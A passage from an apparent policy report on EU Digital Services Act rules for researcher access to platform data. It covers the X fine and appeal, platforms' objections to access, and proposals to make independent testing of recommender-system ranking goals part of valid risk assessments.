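Under Article 40(12), researchers can also request public data, such as posts and their view counts. They apply directly to the company, which makes the first decision. According to Bruns, tracking of these applications suggests that X rejects about three-quarters of them and TikTok approves about three-quarters. Bruns adds that some companies ask applicants for much more information than Article 40 requires.

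On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over this route, in its first decision that a company had breached the Act. The Commission also objected to X's paid blue checkmark, which it considered deceptive, and to X's advertising archive, which was too unreliable for researchers to use (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping as barriers to accessing public data. The Commission decided that a platform may not charge high prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their affiliation or location, or prohibit scraping in its terms. It also rejected X's narrow interpretation of "systemic risk". This could help vetted researchers too, because their requests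 must also concern a systemic risk.

Outsiders know the Commission's reasoning in unusual detail because Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published an inconsistently redacted copy of the decision in January 2026. They called it a "secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, treat that description as part of a long campaign against EU digital rules.

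X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Elon Musk appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. xAI Holdings wants the court to annul the decision, or at least to cancel or reduce the fines on the company, according to the notice *Case T-120/26* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union. X also argues that the Commission's conditions for viewing documents made it hard to prepare a defence, as Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) report in *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal*.

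On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers better and faster access, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will check the result. The appeal continues, and a victory for X could undo the Commission's interpretation of the access rules.

The fine gives other companies a reason to take researchers' requests seriously, but it concerns public data. Even with perfect access to public posts, outsiders could not tell a high ranking weight from a high predicted probability. The Commission has not yet had a vetted researcher's request to enforce, because regulators have not sent any to companies.

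### When research contradicts an assessment

Suppose a vetted researcher obtains the results of a TikTok experiment, and they show that the weight given to viewing time triples exposure to self-harm videos among people in a crisis. Suppose also that TikTok's risk assessment does not mention this effect. The Digital Services Act would not make the finding binding on TikTok or automatically invalidate the assessment.

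The finding still changes TikTok's legal position. Article 34 of the Act requires a diligent assessment of actual and foreseeable effects, and under Recital 90 companies should rely on the best available information and scientific insights. Before the finding was published, TikTok might have argued that it could not have foreseen the effect. After publication, it would have to address the finding in its next assessment or explain convincingly why it is wrong. If TikTok accepts that the risk exists, it must also act to reduce it under Article 35.

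A new study of an existing feature does not trigger a fresh assessment, so TikTok may not have to respond until the next yearly one, which could be eleven months away. But the Commission can open an investigation at any time, and its delegated regulation describes researchers' findings as valuable input for enforcement.

The next auditor should also ask how the company dealt with the study. An auditor would find it hard to call an assessment diligent if it ignored published evidence from the company's own experiments. Asking about the study would improve on an audit in which the company supplies all the evidence.

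Peers notes that the case law has not settled whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaching the Act or must rely on the Commission. If affected users cannot sue, the finding's legal effect depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to pursue it.

Other scientists may also have trouble checking the finding. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that researchers may be unable to share the underlying data with anyone outside their team, including journal reviewers. TikTok could then dispute the analysis with full knowledge of the data, while most independent experts could not judge who was right. A second team could apply for the same data but would have to go through its own vetting.

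## What reasons do platforms give for limiting access, and how strong are they?

Companies have given their reasons for limiting access in court filings and in responses to the Commission's consultations. Some of the fullest statements come from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Companies have not yet had to contest a vetted researcher's application, because regulators had not approved any by September 2026.

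### Trade secrets

CCIA Europe's *Feedback to the Call for Evidence on Data Access Under the DSA* (2023) asked the Commission to treat several kinds of information as confidential by default, including source code, "machine learning or other algorithmic model coefficients" and internal documents such as decisions and memos. Ranking weights are probably model coefficients, and companies are likely to record launch criteria in internal documents. CCIA Europe wanted to exclude confidential information from both regulators' and researchers' requests. If the Commission had agreed, Article 40 would have been almost useless for testing an optimisation goal.

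Companies have good reason to worry about what rivals could learn, especially from their experiments. Suppose a video platform has tested 1,000 ranking changes and launched 100 of them. A rival with the full list could try those 100 first and skip most of the 900 failures, each of which took up engineers' time. A researcher who had studied the list might later go to work for the rival.

The *Digital Services Act* takes this worry into account but does not let a company simply refuse. Under Article 40(5), a company can ask the regulator to amend a request on two grounds:

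- it does not have access to the data;
- giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

The company must also propose another way of providing the data or suitable alternatives to it. According to Recital 21 of the European Commission's delegated regulation, commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, for example by adding security requirements, but not a ground "to automatically refuse access". If a company claims that access would create a vulnerability, the regulator must consider whether the company has substantiated the claim, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce it.

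CCIA Europe asked for a right to decline requests in exceptional circumstances, when a company could show that serious damage was highly likely. The final rules contain no such right, but the word "automatically" leaves a company some room to argue to a regulator that no safe means of access exists for a particular file.

A company asked for a list of its experiments on self-harm videos could not refuse solely because the list was secret. It could, however, propose that researchers read the list on a closed system, with unrelated experiments removed.

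Publication poses a harder problem, because vetted researchers must publish their results and a result can reveal a secret. A team could report that a lower weight on viewing time cut exposure from 6% to 5.5% without printing either weight, but other scientists would then find the result harder to interpret. Regulators may consider proposed non-disclosure agreements when they set the conditions of access. An agreement that protects a specific number is reasonable, but one that lets the company decide what counts as secret could also prevent researchers from publishing an embarrassing finding.

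X published its ranking weights in August 2026, which suggests that weights are less valuable to rivals than companies imply. But X kept its trained model private, and it may have less to lose than a platform whose main advantage is its recommendations.

### Manipulation

Platforms also object that spammers would learn how to cheat their systems. CCIA Europe warned that publishing confidential data could lead to "the exploitation of such data by malicious actors" and undermine content moderation.

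X's published weights show how disclosure could plausibly help spammers. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and liking it has a weight of 0.5. If a spammer's fake accounts could raise the predicted chance of a link copy by 0.1 percentage points, the post's score would rise by 0.02. Gaining as much from likes would take a rise of four percentage points in the predicted chance of a like. A spammer who has seen the weights therefore knows which prediction to work on. But the formula uses predictions for each reader instead of a simple count, so the spammer still has to fool the model, which is harder than copying a link many times.

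There is some evidence of manipulation around the time of Twitter's first code release, on 31 March 2023. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public register of software flaws, lists a weakness in the released algorithm that let groups of accounts damage someone's reputation score by jointly unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting them. According to the entry, attackers exploited this in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that it had deliberately let such reactions affect ranking. It is doubtful that the release caused the manipulation, because the code became public only on the last day of March and people can organise a mass blocking campaign without reading any code.

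Since the later releases, developers and marketers have published guides to the reactions with the highest weights. Antipov, for instance, writes in a headline that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like. Such guides show that people want to exploit the weights, but not that they succeed. X could investigate this by checking whether link copying rose after 13 August 2026, particularly on promotional posts.

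Even good evidence of gaming would count mainly against public release. A spammer learns nothing from weights that five researchers examine on a closed system, unless someone leaks them. CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024) raises the possibility that criminals will hack or intimidate researchers to get the data. That is a fair reason for strict security, but companies already manage the same risk with their own engineers, who need the weights to do their jobs.

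The danger also depends on which information leaks. A spammer who knew the exact threshold at which a filter removes a post could stay just below it, but would gain little from the results of a two-year-old A/B test on dieting videos. X seems to make a similar distinction, since it published its weights but masked several cutoffs. The objection is therefore strong for spam filters, weaker for current weights and very weak for past experiments.

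### Privacy

Companies can cite a well-known case of an academic misusing data. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, gathered Facebook data through a personality quiz and passed them to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the data covered up to 87 million people. CCIA Europe argued that the Commission's draft rules paid too little attention to users' rights, and asked for data to be anonymised and aggregated and for confidentiality agreements.

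Removing names from viewing histories does not make them anonymous. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, and one user in a thousand has watched each of three obscure videos. If people's tastes were unrelated, the expected number who had watched all three would be

100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.1

Someone who knows a neighbour watched those three videos could therefore probably find the neighbour's record and read the rest of it. It might take four or five videos, since tastes overlap, but few people would want a stranger to have a complete list of what they watched.

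The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, faced a similar problem in 2026, when the Commission planned to make Google share search and click data with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called click data highly unique but accepted a form of anonymisation backed by contracts. The board's chair, Talus (2026), cautioned that the measures might not be enough where the legal or practical circumstances differ. The case shows that regulators will consider allowing companies to share sensitive behavioural data under conditions, but it doesn't give researchers a ready-made method.

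The board's general guidance does not settle the matter either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September, have sections on recommender systems and risk assessment but none on researchers' access. They do treat ranking itself as a privacy issue. The board thinks showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, notably when it can have serious consequences for them. It also thinks a company that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Meta objected that the draft conflated two laws with different aims.

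In the delegated regulation, the European Commission states that Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act creates a legal obligation under the GDPR, which gives companies a lawful basis for handing over the personal data a regulator has requested, so they cannot claim that privacy law forbids them to comply. Researchers must also show that they have assessed the risks.

For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment. Researchers log in to a closed system and run their analysis there, so the viewing histories never reach their own computers. The operator has to:

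- give each researcher an individual login;
- limit them to the data in the approved request;
- guard against unauthorised copying or changes;
- keep logs of who had access, so that others can check how the researchers used the data.

Typically, someone also checks the results before they leave the system, to make sure that a table of averages contains no individual records.

Either the platform or a third party can run the environment, and the choice matters for a test of optimisation goals. CCIA Europe wanted companies to be able to monitor activity on any system through which researchers get data. A platform that did so could see which hypotheses a team was testing and prepare its response, or change its ranking, before the team published. A university or statistical office running the environment has no interest in doing either.

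With these protections, privacy is still a strong reason to keep individual histories on a closed system, but a poor reason to withhold experimental results. If one person in a test group of a million watched 50 extra dieting videos in a week, the group's average would rise by 0.00005, which would not show in a published figure of 2.31. The risk returns when groups are small. If a table covered only four people in a crisis in one town, someone who knew three of them might work out what the fourth had watched. The regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum group size, though that could rule out research on the rarest and most vulnerable users.

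### Complexity

CCIA Europe warned that detailed data without proper context could give regulators "a distorted view of the facts". Meta raised concerns about researchers' competence, according to a summary of Annabell's study.

A company could add that its feed has no single goal. Its formula combines many predictions, and the staff who work on advertising, safety and user growth want different things from it. An outsider who saw one weight and claimed that the platform "optimises for outrage" would be wrong about how it works.

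Outsiders do misread platform data, as some readers of X's weights did when they overlooked how rare reports are. X corrected them by publishing more information, which is usually the best remedy. A company that fears misreading has a good reason to supply documentation with its data, as the delegated regulation already requires.

The lack of a single goal also doesn't prevent researchers from studying a company's aims, because its launch decisions show which losses it accepts for which gains. For each decision, researchers need the test results and the rule used to make it, or the company's admission that there was no rule.

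Complexity does limit what researchers can claim. An experiment can show that a change increased exposure to self-harm videos by 5%, but not that TikTok wants people to see them. Companies should also have a chance to correct factual errors. CCIA Europe asked for companies to be able to comment on any publication that uses their data, which seems reasonable if the comments have a deadline and the researchers have the final say. It also suggested a review before publication, particularly for custom datasets, but this would be risky if the company did the review.

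### Cost and "fishing expeditions"

Companies say that broad requests would waste their time. CCIA Europe wanted to stop requests from turning into "fishing expeditions seeking unrelated information", and objected to researchers asking for a lot of data and deciding later which part was relevant. A badly defined request can be expensive, because engineers may have to find records in several systems, work out what old labels mean, remove personal details and answer questions for months.

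Researchers reply that they cannot be precise about data they have never seen. *Seeing in the dark* calls this a problem of unknown unknowns and argues that broad access, including to data about the system as a whole, can be necessary. *Who gets to see inside?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, records a related concern that demanding very precise requests could prevent researchers from finding risks nobody has anticipated.

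In 2024, CCIA Europe asked the Commission to drop the requirement to publish an overview of each platform's data, calling it "an undue burden on platforms". The association cited cost and security, and a detailed inventory could indeed help hackers. But a good public inventory would help both researchers and platforms, because researchers who know what data exists can ask for less of it. A platform that doesn't publish one has little basis for objecting that researchers ask for too much.

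The association's other requests had mixed success, as a comparison with the European Commission's final rules shows.

| What CCIA Europe asked for in December 2024 | What the final rules provide |
|---|---|
| No public overview of data | A public catalogue, which need not be exhaustive |
| Examples of data limited to metrics such as views | Examples that include A/B test results |
| No duty to generate new data | The non-existence of data can justify an amendment |
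| More than five working days for regulators to review applications | 80 working days |
| Full applications for companies to inspect | A summary of each application |
| Three working days, instead of 24 hours, to report that access has begun or ended | Three working days |

The companies did best on procedure and worst on the range of data. Other organisations also responded to the consultation, so the table does not show how much influence the association had.

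Neither of its responses estimates what access would cost. The total has probably been small so far, because regulators received only 49 applications in the scheme's first seven months, or about two for each designated service. If every application had succeeded and taken an engineer three months, the average service would have spent six months of one person's time. For comparison, Mosnar and colleagues needed nine person-months just to repeat some earlier audits of TikTok from the outside. Costs could rise sharply if the scheme becomes popular, and they would be harder for Wikipedia to bear than for Meta.

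Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Open Sesame?* that researchers applying for data access must document their project's funding, but funders typically want to know that the data will be available before they commit money. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that this problem is worst for independent and early-career researchers, who often also lack legal support. Because so few people can apply, platforms seem unlikely to receive many speculative requests for now.

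### Free expression and American law

Some opponents reject the Act altogether. ADF International (2026), a legal campaign group that supports X's appeal against its fine, calls the Act "an EU censorship law". A more careful version of the argument is that a company expresses editorial judgement through its feed, as a newspaper does through its front page, and that a government that can make the company explain its ranking can also press it to favour or bury particular opinions.

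American courts have accepted parts of this argument. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court wrote that platforms engage in expression when they compile feeds according to their own content standards. But the majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online. Ranking purely for predicted engagement is close to that description, so the ruling does not settle how far American law protects it.

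The federal appeals court for the western United States issued two rulings on compelled disclosure in the same year, both concerning Californian laws.

- In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that companies write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk.
- In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with X against a requirement to report how platforms define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

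In each case the judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions on contested subjects. American courts more readily uphold requirements to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. That test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, and courts disagree about how far it applies beyond advertising.

A company states a fact when it discloses a reply weight of 5 or a 5% rise in exposure to dieting videos, but it has to give an opinion when it assesses its own effect on civic discourse. On the reasoning of the Californian cases, companies would therefore find it easier to challenge the Act's requirement to write risk assessments than to challenge researchers' access to the numbers behind them.

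American constitutional law does not bind the European Union, and the Act covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the company is based. CCIA Europe's *Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data* (2023) relies instead on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy, intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. The EU can limit these rights by law if the limits are proportionate, and the closed systems and vetting described above are meant to keep the limits proportionate.

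According to the court notice, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X's parent company argues that the Commission read Article 40(12), on researchers' access, too broadly and imposed duties that the article does not contain. The company does not base this argument on free expression. It raises free speech and the freedom to conduct a business in a separate plea about Article 25, which bans deceptive design.

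The concern about state pressure still deserves an answer, because regulators can see the same kinds of data as researchers. A list of accounts that a platform has demoted for "misinformation" would reveal a good deal more to a government about whose opinions the platform favours than the weight given to viewing time, which would reveal little. A regulator should therefore ask for stronger reasons before approving a request for the list.

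The US government has also put political pressure on the EU. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules affecting American technology companies, and the White House named the Digital Services Act among the laws it would scrutinise. *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Commission adopted its rules on data access just before an August deadline in trade talks with the United States. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Act, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group.

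These measures may affect how much access researchers get, though they are not evidence that access is wrong. A company that expects the US government to intervene has less reason to cooperate. The Commission has since issued findings against TikTok and Meta, so the pressure has not stopped enforcement. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has slowed enforcement or made the Commission more willing to settle.

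### Closed tools, restrictive terms and lawsuits

A company can also limit research without giving a regulator any reason, by withdrawing tools it had offered voluntarily. Researchers relied on such free tools for years. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, the next year. Neither tool revealed ranking weights, but researchers used them to see which posts spread, and a long-running study could not easily continue with a replacement that covered different data.

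The replacements have entry conditions that the Act does not require. *Access Granted*, by Democracy Reporting International (DRI), found that TikTok asked applicants for a record of academic work on their subject, while Meta asked lead researchers to show that they could program. These conditions may keep out some careless users, but they also keep out campaign groups and journalists with relevant experience. DRI applied to X in April 2024 and had received no conclusive answer four months later.

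Access to public data has since improved at some companies. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. These increases could mean that the companies became more generous or that applicants learned what to write. In a small survey of applicants, the average wait for a decision was 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube, though the YouTube average comes from only three applications.

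Terms of service that forbid scraping are another barrier. X has promised to stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Board for Digital Services, which the Commission consulted, considered the plan insufficient overall, partly because of weaknesses in its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points.

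Companies have also threatened or sued people who study them. In 2021, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch was using data from volunteers' browsers to investigate how Instagram ranked posts. It ended the project after Facebook said the work broke its terms and made what AlgorithmWatch understood as a threat of legal action. That year, Facebook also disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

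X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group published reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had obtained data improperly and cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit can punish a small organisation, which has to pay lawyers and spend months on its defence. Hogan Lovells notes that X also fought two civil society organisations in a Berlin court over access to public data.

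Before the Act, independent researchers had to either work in a legal grey zone or collaborate closely with a platform, according to Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. Vetted researchers avoid that choice because a regulator orders the company to provide the data. Researchers who run artificial accounts or browser extensions may still face it, even though such outside tests are the main way to check whether the data a company supplies are complete.

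### What counts as "data"

Companies can also limit access by arguing for a narrow definition of the data they must share. Annabell examined ten responses to the Commission's 2024 consultation that together covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw, quantitative datasets. X, however, objected to giving researchers raw data, so if regulators accepted both positions, researchers would have almost nothing left to request.

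CCIA Europe based its narrow reading on the text of the Act, which mentions the number of views a post received before the platform removed it. The association said this approach "limits data to metrics". But the sentence it quoted says that requests "could cover, for example," such numbers, so they are only one example of what requests could cover.

Meta's position is more defensible. It insisted that companies should not have to create new data, for instance by building software to log something they do not currently record. Meta is probably correct, because the right in Article 40(4) covers existing data. But companies decide what to record. If a company never measures how often people in a crisis see self-harm videos, it can truthfully tell a researcher that it has no such figure. The researcher could still ask for the viewing histories and calculate the figure on a closed system, but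 that would replace a low-risk request for an average with a high-risk request for personal data.

The catalogues published since November 2025 show that companies have wide discretion over what they list. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to datasets and tools they already offered, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu listed mainly numerical measures. The online fashion shop Zalando had the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on content moderation. Zalando also faces rivals and has trade secrets and customers' personal data to protect, so other companies will find it hard to argue that merely listing their experiments would be dangerous.

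## How could outside testing be made a condition of a valid risk assessment?

Zalando lists its A/B tests and X publishes its ranking weights, both largely by choice. A testing requirement would have to work on companies that prefer not to disclose such information.

The *Digital Services Act* does not classify assessments as valid or invalid, because nobody has to approve one before the company publishes it. A poor assessment breaches Article 34, but the Commission can fine the company only after an investigation that may take years. If outside testing were a condition of validity, an assessment without it would count as incomplete from the start.

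### What a requirement would have to contain

A company would first have to state its goal at every level, from the launch metrics to the ranking weights and the rule for combining predictions, including any versions it is testing.

The tester would then fix a plan before anyone sees results. Suppose a new ranking is harmful, and each of five reasonable measures has a 20% chance of missing the harm. A company that must name one measure in advance would report no harm 20% of the time. If it could check all five and report the most favourable, it would report no harm 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the errors are independent.

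The plan should also fix the number of users. In the earlier example, a new ranking added 0.11 extreme dieting videos per user per week, and individual figures had a standard deviation of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 0.11² ≈ 130,000

users in each group. A company that ran a much smaller test would usually find "no significant increase" and could truthfully say so.

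The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) already requires audit reports to list the tests the auditor planned before starting work, and any later changes to the plan. But the public first sees the plan in the finished report, so it cannot check that the plan existed earlier. Auditors could solve this by depositing the plan with the regulator on the first day of the audit.

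Somebody other than the platform should choose the tester. A regulator could pick one from a list of approved firms and universities and bill the company. But this would achieve little if the company still set the standard. The audit rules require auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor compliance. During the consultation on those rules, auditing firms said they would find it difficult to set criteria without benchmarks from companies or third parties.

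The results would have to be public, apart from redactions the company can justify. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires that confidentiality not impair the audit and provides for a second version of the report without confidential information. Under Article 42, the company decides what to remove and explains its reasons only to the regulators. A testing rule should require the company to publish a reason for each redaction and let a regulator overrule its decision. The company might have good reason to redact a ranking weight, but it would hardly ever have good reason to redact how that weight affects users.

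Major changes would require a new test. Article 34 already requires a new assessment before a company deploys features with a "critical impact", but it sets no numerical threshold. A rule could require a new test whenever the company's own A/B test shows that a change raises exposure to a listed harm by more than 1%. It could also require a quarterly comparison with a group of users kept on an old ranking, to catch smaller changes that add up. A public record of changes would help outsiders check that the company retests when it should. Tech Policy Press' *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* mentions advocacy groups' suggestion that platforms publicly log all major changes to their systems.

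Finally, a company that refuses access must face consequences. Under the audit rules, auditors who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable confidence only have to explain why. A negative conclusion on any single duty makes the whole audit opinion negative, but a missing conclusion does not, so a company can be better off withholding evidence than supplying unfavourable evidence.

However, the same rules contain a partial remedy, because auditors must also judge whether the company cooperated with the current audit. If it refused to show them its ranking weights, they could reach a negative conclusion on that point, and the company would fail the whole audit. This works only if the auditor is willing to fail a paying client. A testing requirement would make the failure automatic unless the company could show that the request was irrelevant or impossible to meet.

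Even a failed audit currently has mild consequences. The company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not. If the assessment were treated as incomplete, the company would also be in breach of Article 34, and the Commission could punish that breach without first proving that the ranking had caused harm.

### What campaigners and researchers have proposed

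The most detailed list of what companies should hand over comes from Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, and the campaign network People vs Big Tech. *Fixing Recommender Systems* (Szymielewicz and Głowacka, 2023) asks very large platforms for a diagram of the whole recommender system and, for each model in it, the input features and their relative importance, the training data and the loss function. A loss function measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and engineers train the model to minimise it.

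The loss function alone can be a poor guide to the goal, because it need not reflect the ranking weights. Szymielewicz and Głowacka partly cover this gap in their checklist by also asking what weights the company gives to signals such as comments and viewing time, how it measures performance on the live service, and whether people who choose a chronological feed are less likely to keep using the platform. They ask about emergency measures like Facebook's in 2020 and their results too. But they do not ask for launch criteria or a complete list of A/B tests, and they do not say what should happen to a company that refuses to answer.

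Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, wants platforms to explain their recommender systems to the public as well as to specialists. It proposes a single page that documents how the system works, with a change log and any differences between countries. Platforms should publish the metrics their systems optimise for, according to *Moving Toward More Responsible Recommendations* (Gahntz, 2023). Mozilla also wants researchers to be able to test the system itself and to be protected from lawsuits when they collect data on their own.

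Mozilla warns against audits that become a "box-ticking exercise" and wants independent auditors to publish their reports. Under its proposal, however, platforms would commission the audits, and regulators would make them compulsory only "if necessary". The proposal also does not settle what a recommender system must do to pass.

Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, base their proposal on public health rather than disclosure. Under it, a company could maximise whatever it likes until its product measurably harms a population. They would begin by measuring mental health and trust between people with short questionnaires that researchers already use, such as a two-question screen for depression and a question about whether "most people can be trusted".

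The company would add such measures to experiments it already runs:

- It would test a major new feature on a small group before launching it widely.
- For a stream of small changes, each product team would compare users who have the changes with a group that does not, at least once a quarter.
- A product without such groups would keep a random sample of users on the old version. If the new version did worse, the company would return to the last version that had passed a test.

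Lubin and Gilbert want evaluators without a financial stake, probably from universities or non-profits. A platform's duties would grow with its number of monthly users. A platform with 1 million would submit a plan, one with 10 million would collect data, and one with 50 million would face enforceable quarterly assessments. At 100 million, assessments would become monthly, and the platform would also have to test individual launches in its most popular products.

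This is the only one of these proposals that would directly limit what a platform may optimise. But it compares each version with the previous one, which is a serious weakness. Suppose 6% of the videos shown to people in a crisis concern self-harm, and every new version leaves that figure unchanged. The platform would pass every comparison, even though it would fail a fixed limit of 2%. Lubin and Gilbert also leave open who decides whether a platform has passed.

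The table compares these three proposals with the parts of a requirement described above.

| Part of a requirement | *Fixing Recommender Systems* | Mozilla | Lubin and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of goals and weights | Yes | Goals and signals | No |
| Tests fixed in advance | Questions only | No | Measures, thresholds and groups |
| Tester the platform did not choose | No | Researchers, but not auditors | Independent, but nobody named to appoint them |
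| Public results | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Retesting after changes | No | Change log only | Yes |
| Consequence of refusing access | None | None | None specified, though harm triggers a return to an older version |

Panoptykon has since moved towards advocating changes to the goals themselves. People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, another briefing that Szymielewicz drafted, calls for feeds based on what users explicitly ask for and on the credibility of sources. It accepts that new designs could cause new harms, but leaves the testing to platforms, with guidance from the Commission and its research centre on algorithms.

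*Reclaiming the Algorithm* (Szymielewicz, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is for the EU to make large platforms let users replace the built-in ranking with one from an independent provider. This could reduce the harm a single company's goal can do. But users would still need to know what the new ranking maximises, and there would be more goals to test. Providers with fewer than 45 million users would not have to write a risk assessment, so a testing requirement attached to those assessments would not cover them.

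### What the Commission could do under the present law

Most of the legal routes need no new legislation, but none of them creates the full requirement.

| Route in the Act | What the Commission could do | Main limit | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, Article 35 | Recommend outside tests for particular risks | Not binding | No |
| Audit rules, Article 37 | Require a test of the ranking goal in audits | The company would probably still choose the auditor | No, but Parliament or governments could block the change |
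| Technical standards, Article 44 | Promote a common test method | Voluntary | No |
| Commitments, Article 71 | Make a company's promise of testing binding | The company must be under investigation and offer it | No |
| Appointed experts, Article 72 | Send in testers of its own choice | Case by case, and results can stay confidential | No |
| Amendment of the Act | Make testing a condition of every assessment | Needs agreement between Parliament and governments | Yes |

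The European Commission could use guidelines to prompt outside testing, because of a provision in the audit rules. Auditors must test an algorithmic system when they have "reasonable doubts" about a company's compliance, and the rules deem such doubts to arise when Commission guidance points to a risk. A guideline that identified ranking for viewing time as a risk to minors would therefore give auditors a strong legal reason to test systems that rank this way.

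Auditors might still choose an easy test, such as whether a button works, or could argue that a general guideline is no reason to doubt a particular company. The Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 provide a precedent, as they recognise that recommender systems can shape public opinion. But Szymielewicz observes that regulators have been cautious in enforcement about connecting electoral risks to these systems.

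Reports by the European Board for Digital Services (2026) count as grounds for doubt in the same way. The Board published its second report on 1 July. According to Watolla, the first was little help to auditors because it identified no good practices. A report that named a sound method for testing a ranking goal would be far more useful.

A more direct route is to amend the audit rules. The Commission can do this itself under Article 37, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. The amended rules could require auditors to check launch metrics and ranking weights, and could set a minimum sample for experiments. It is doubtful that the Commission could also take the choice of auditor away from companies. The current rules assume that the company selects and contracts the auditor, and changing this might go beyond the technical details that lawmakers left to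 the Commission.

A technical standard could supply the missing method, for example by specifying how to compare two rankings and the smallest effect the test must be able to detect. Standards are voluntary under Article 44, but an auditor who ignored a recognised one would have to explain why.

Commitments can achieve the most with a single company. TikTok could offer to let outside researchers design an experiment on its feed, and the Commission could make the offer binding and close the case in return. TikTok has made such a deal before, though not on ranking. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok had up to 12 months to carry out those earlier commitments while its recommender systems remained under investigation. The Commission also extended its proceedings on X's recommender systems in January 2026, so X could make a similar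 offer. If the Commission instead finds a breach of the duties on risk assessment, the company must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit.

Under Article 72, the Commission can already appoint independent experts and auditors the platform did not choose, and order the company to give access to its databases and algorithms. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for failing to comply. But these experts help the Commission monitor the company and have no duty to publish their findings. Unless the Commission used this power for every large platform every year, most assessments would still go untested.

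Only an amendment to the Act could make a test a required part of every assessment. According to Szymielewicz, the EU plans to revise the Act in 2027. A separate Digital Fairness Act might come sooner, as the Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2026, according to CETEP's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026). The Digital Fairness Act is a consumer law aimed at manipulative design and unfair personalisation, so it could cover smaller platforms too. But it would be less suited to tests on elections or public debate, because these affect people who never use the service.

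### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain has a legal basis for giving researchers access to platform data but no working system. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created powers to set one up for research on online safety. As of September 2026, Britain still had to decide how to govern, fund and design it, according to Boutopoulou. A report she led proposes an independent body to handle data that researchers cannot get by scraping or from volunteers.

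A British power comes closer to compulsory testing. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a company's compliance at the company's expense. The company pays but does not choose who examines it, whereas in Article 37 audits it does both. However, Ofcom decides when to use the power, so a British risk assessment can be valid without such a report.

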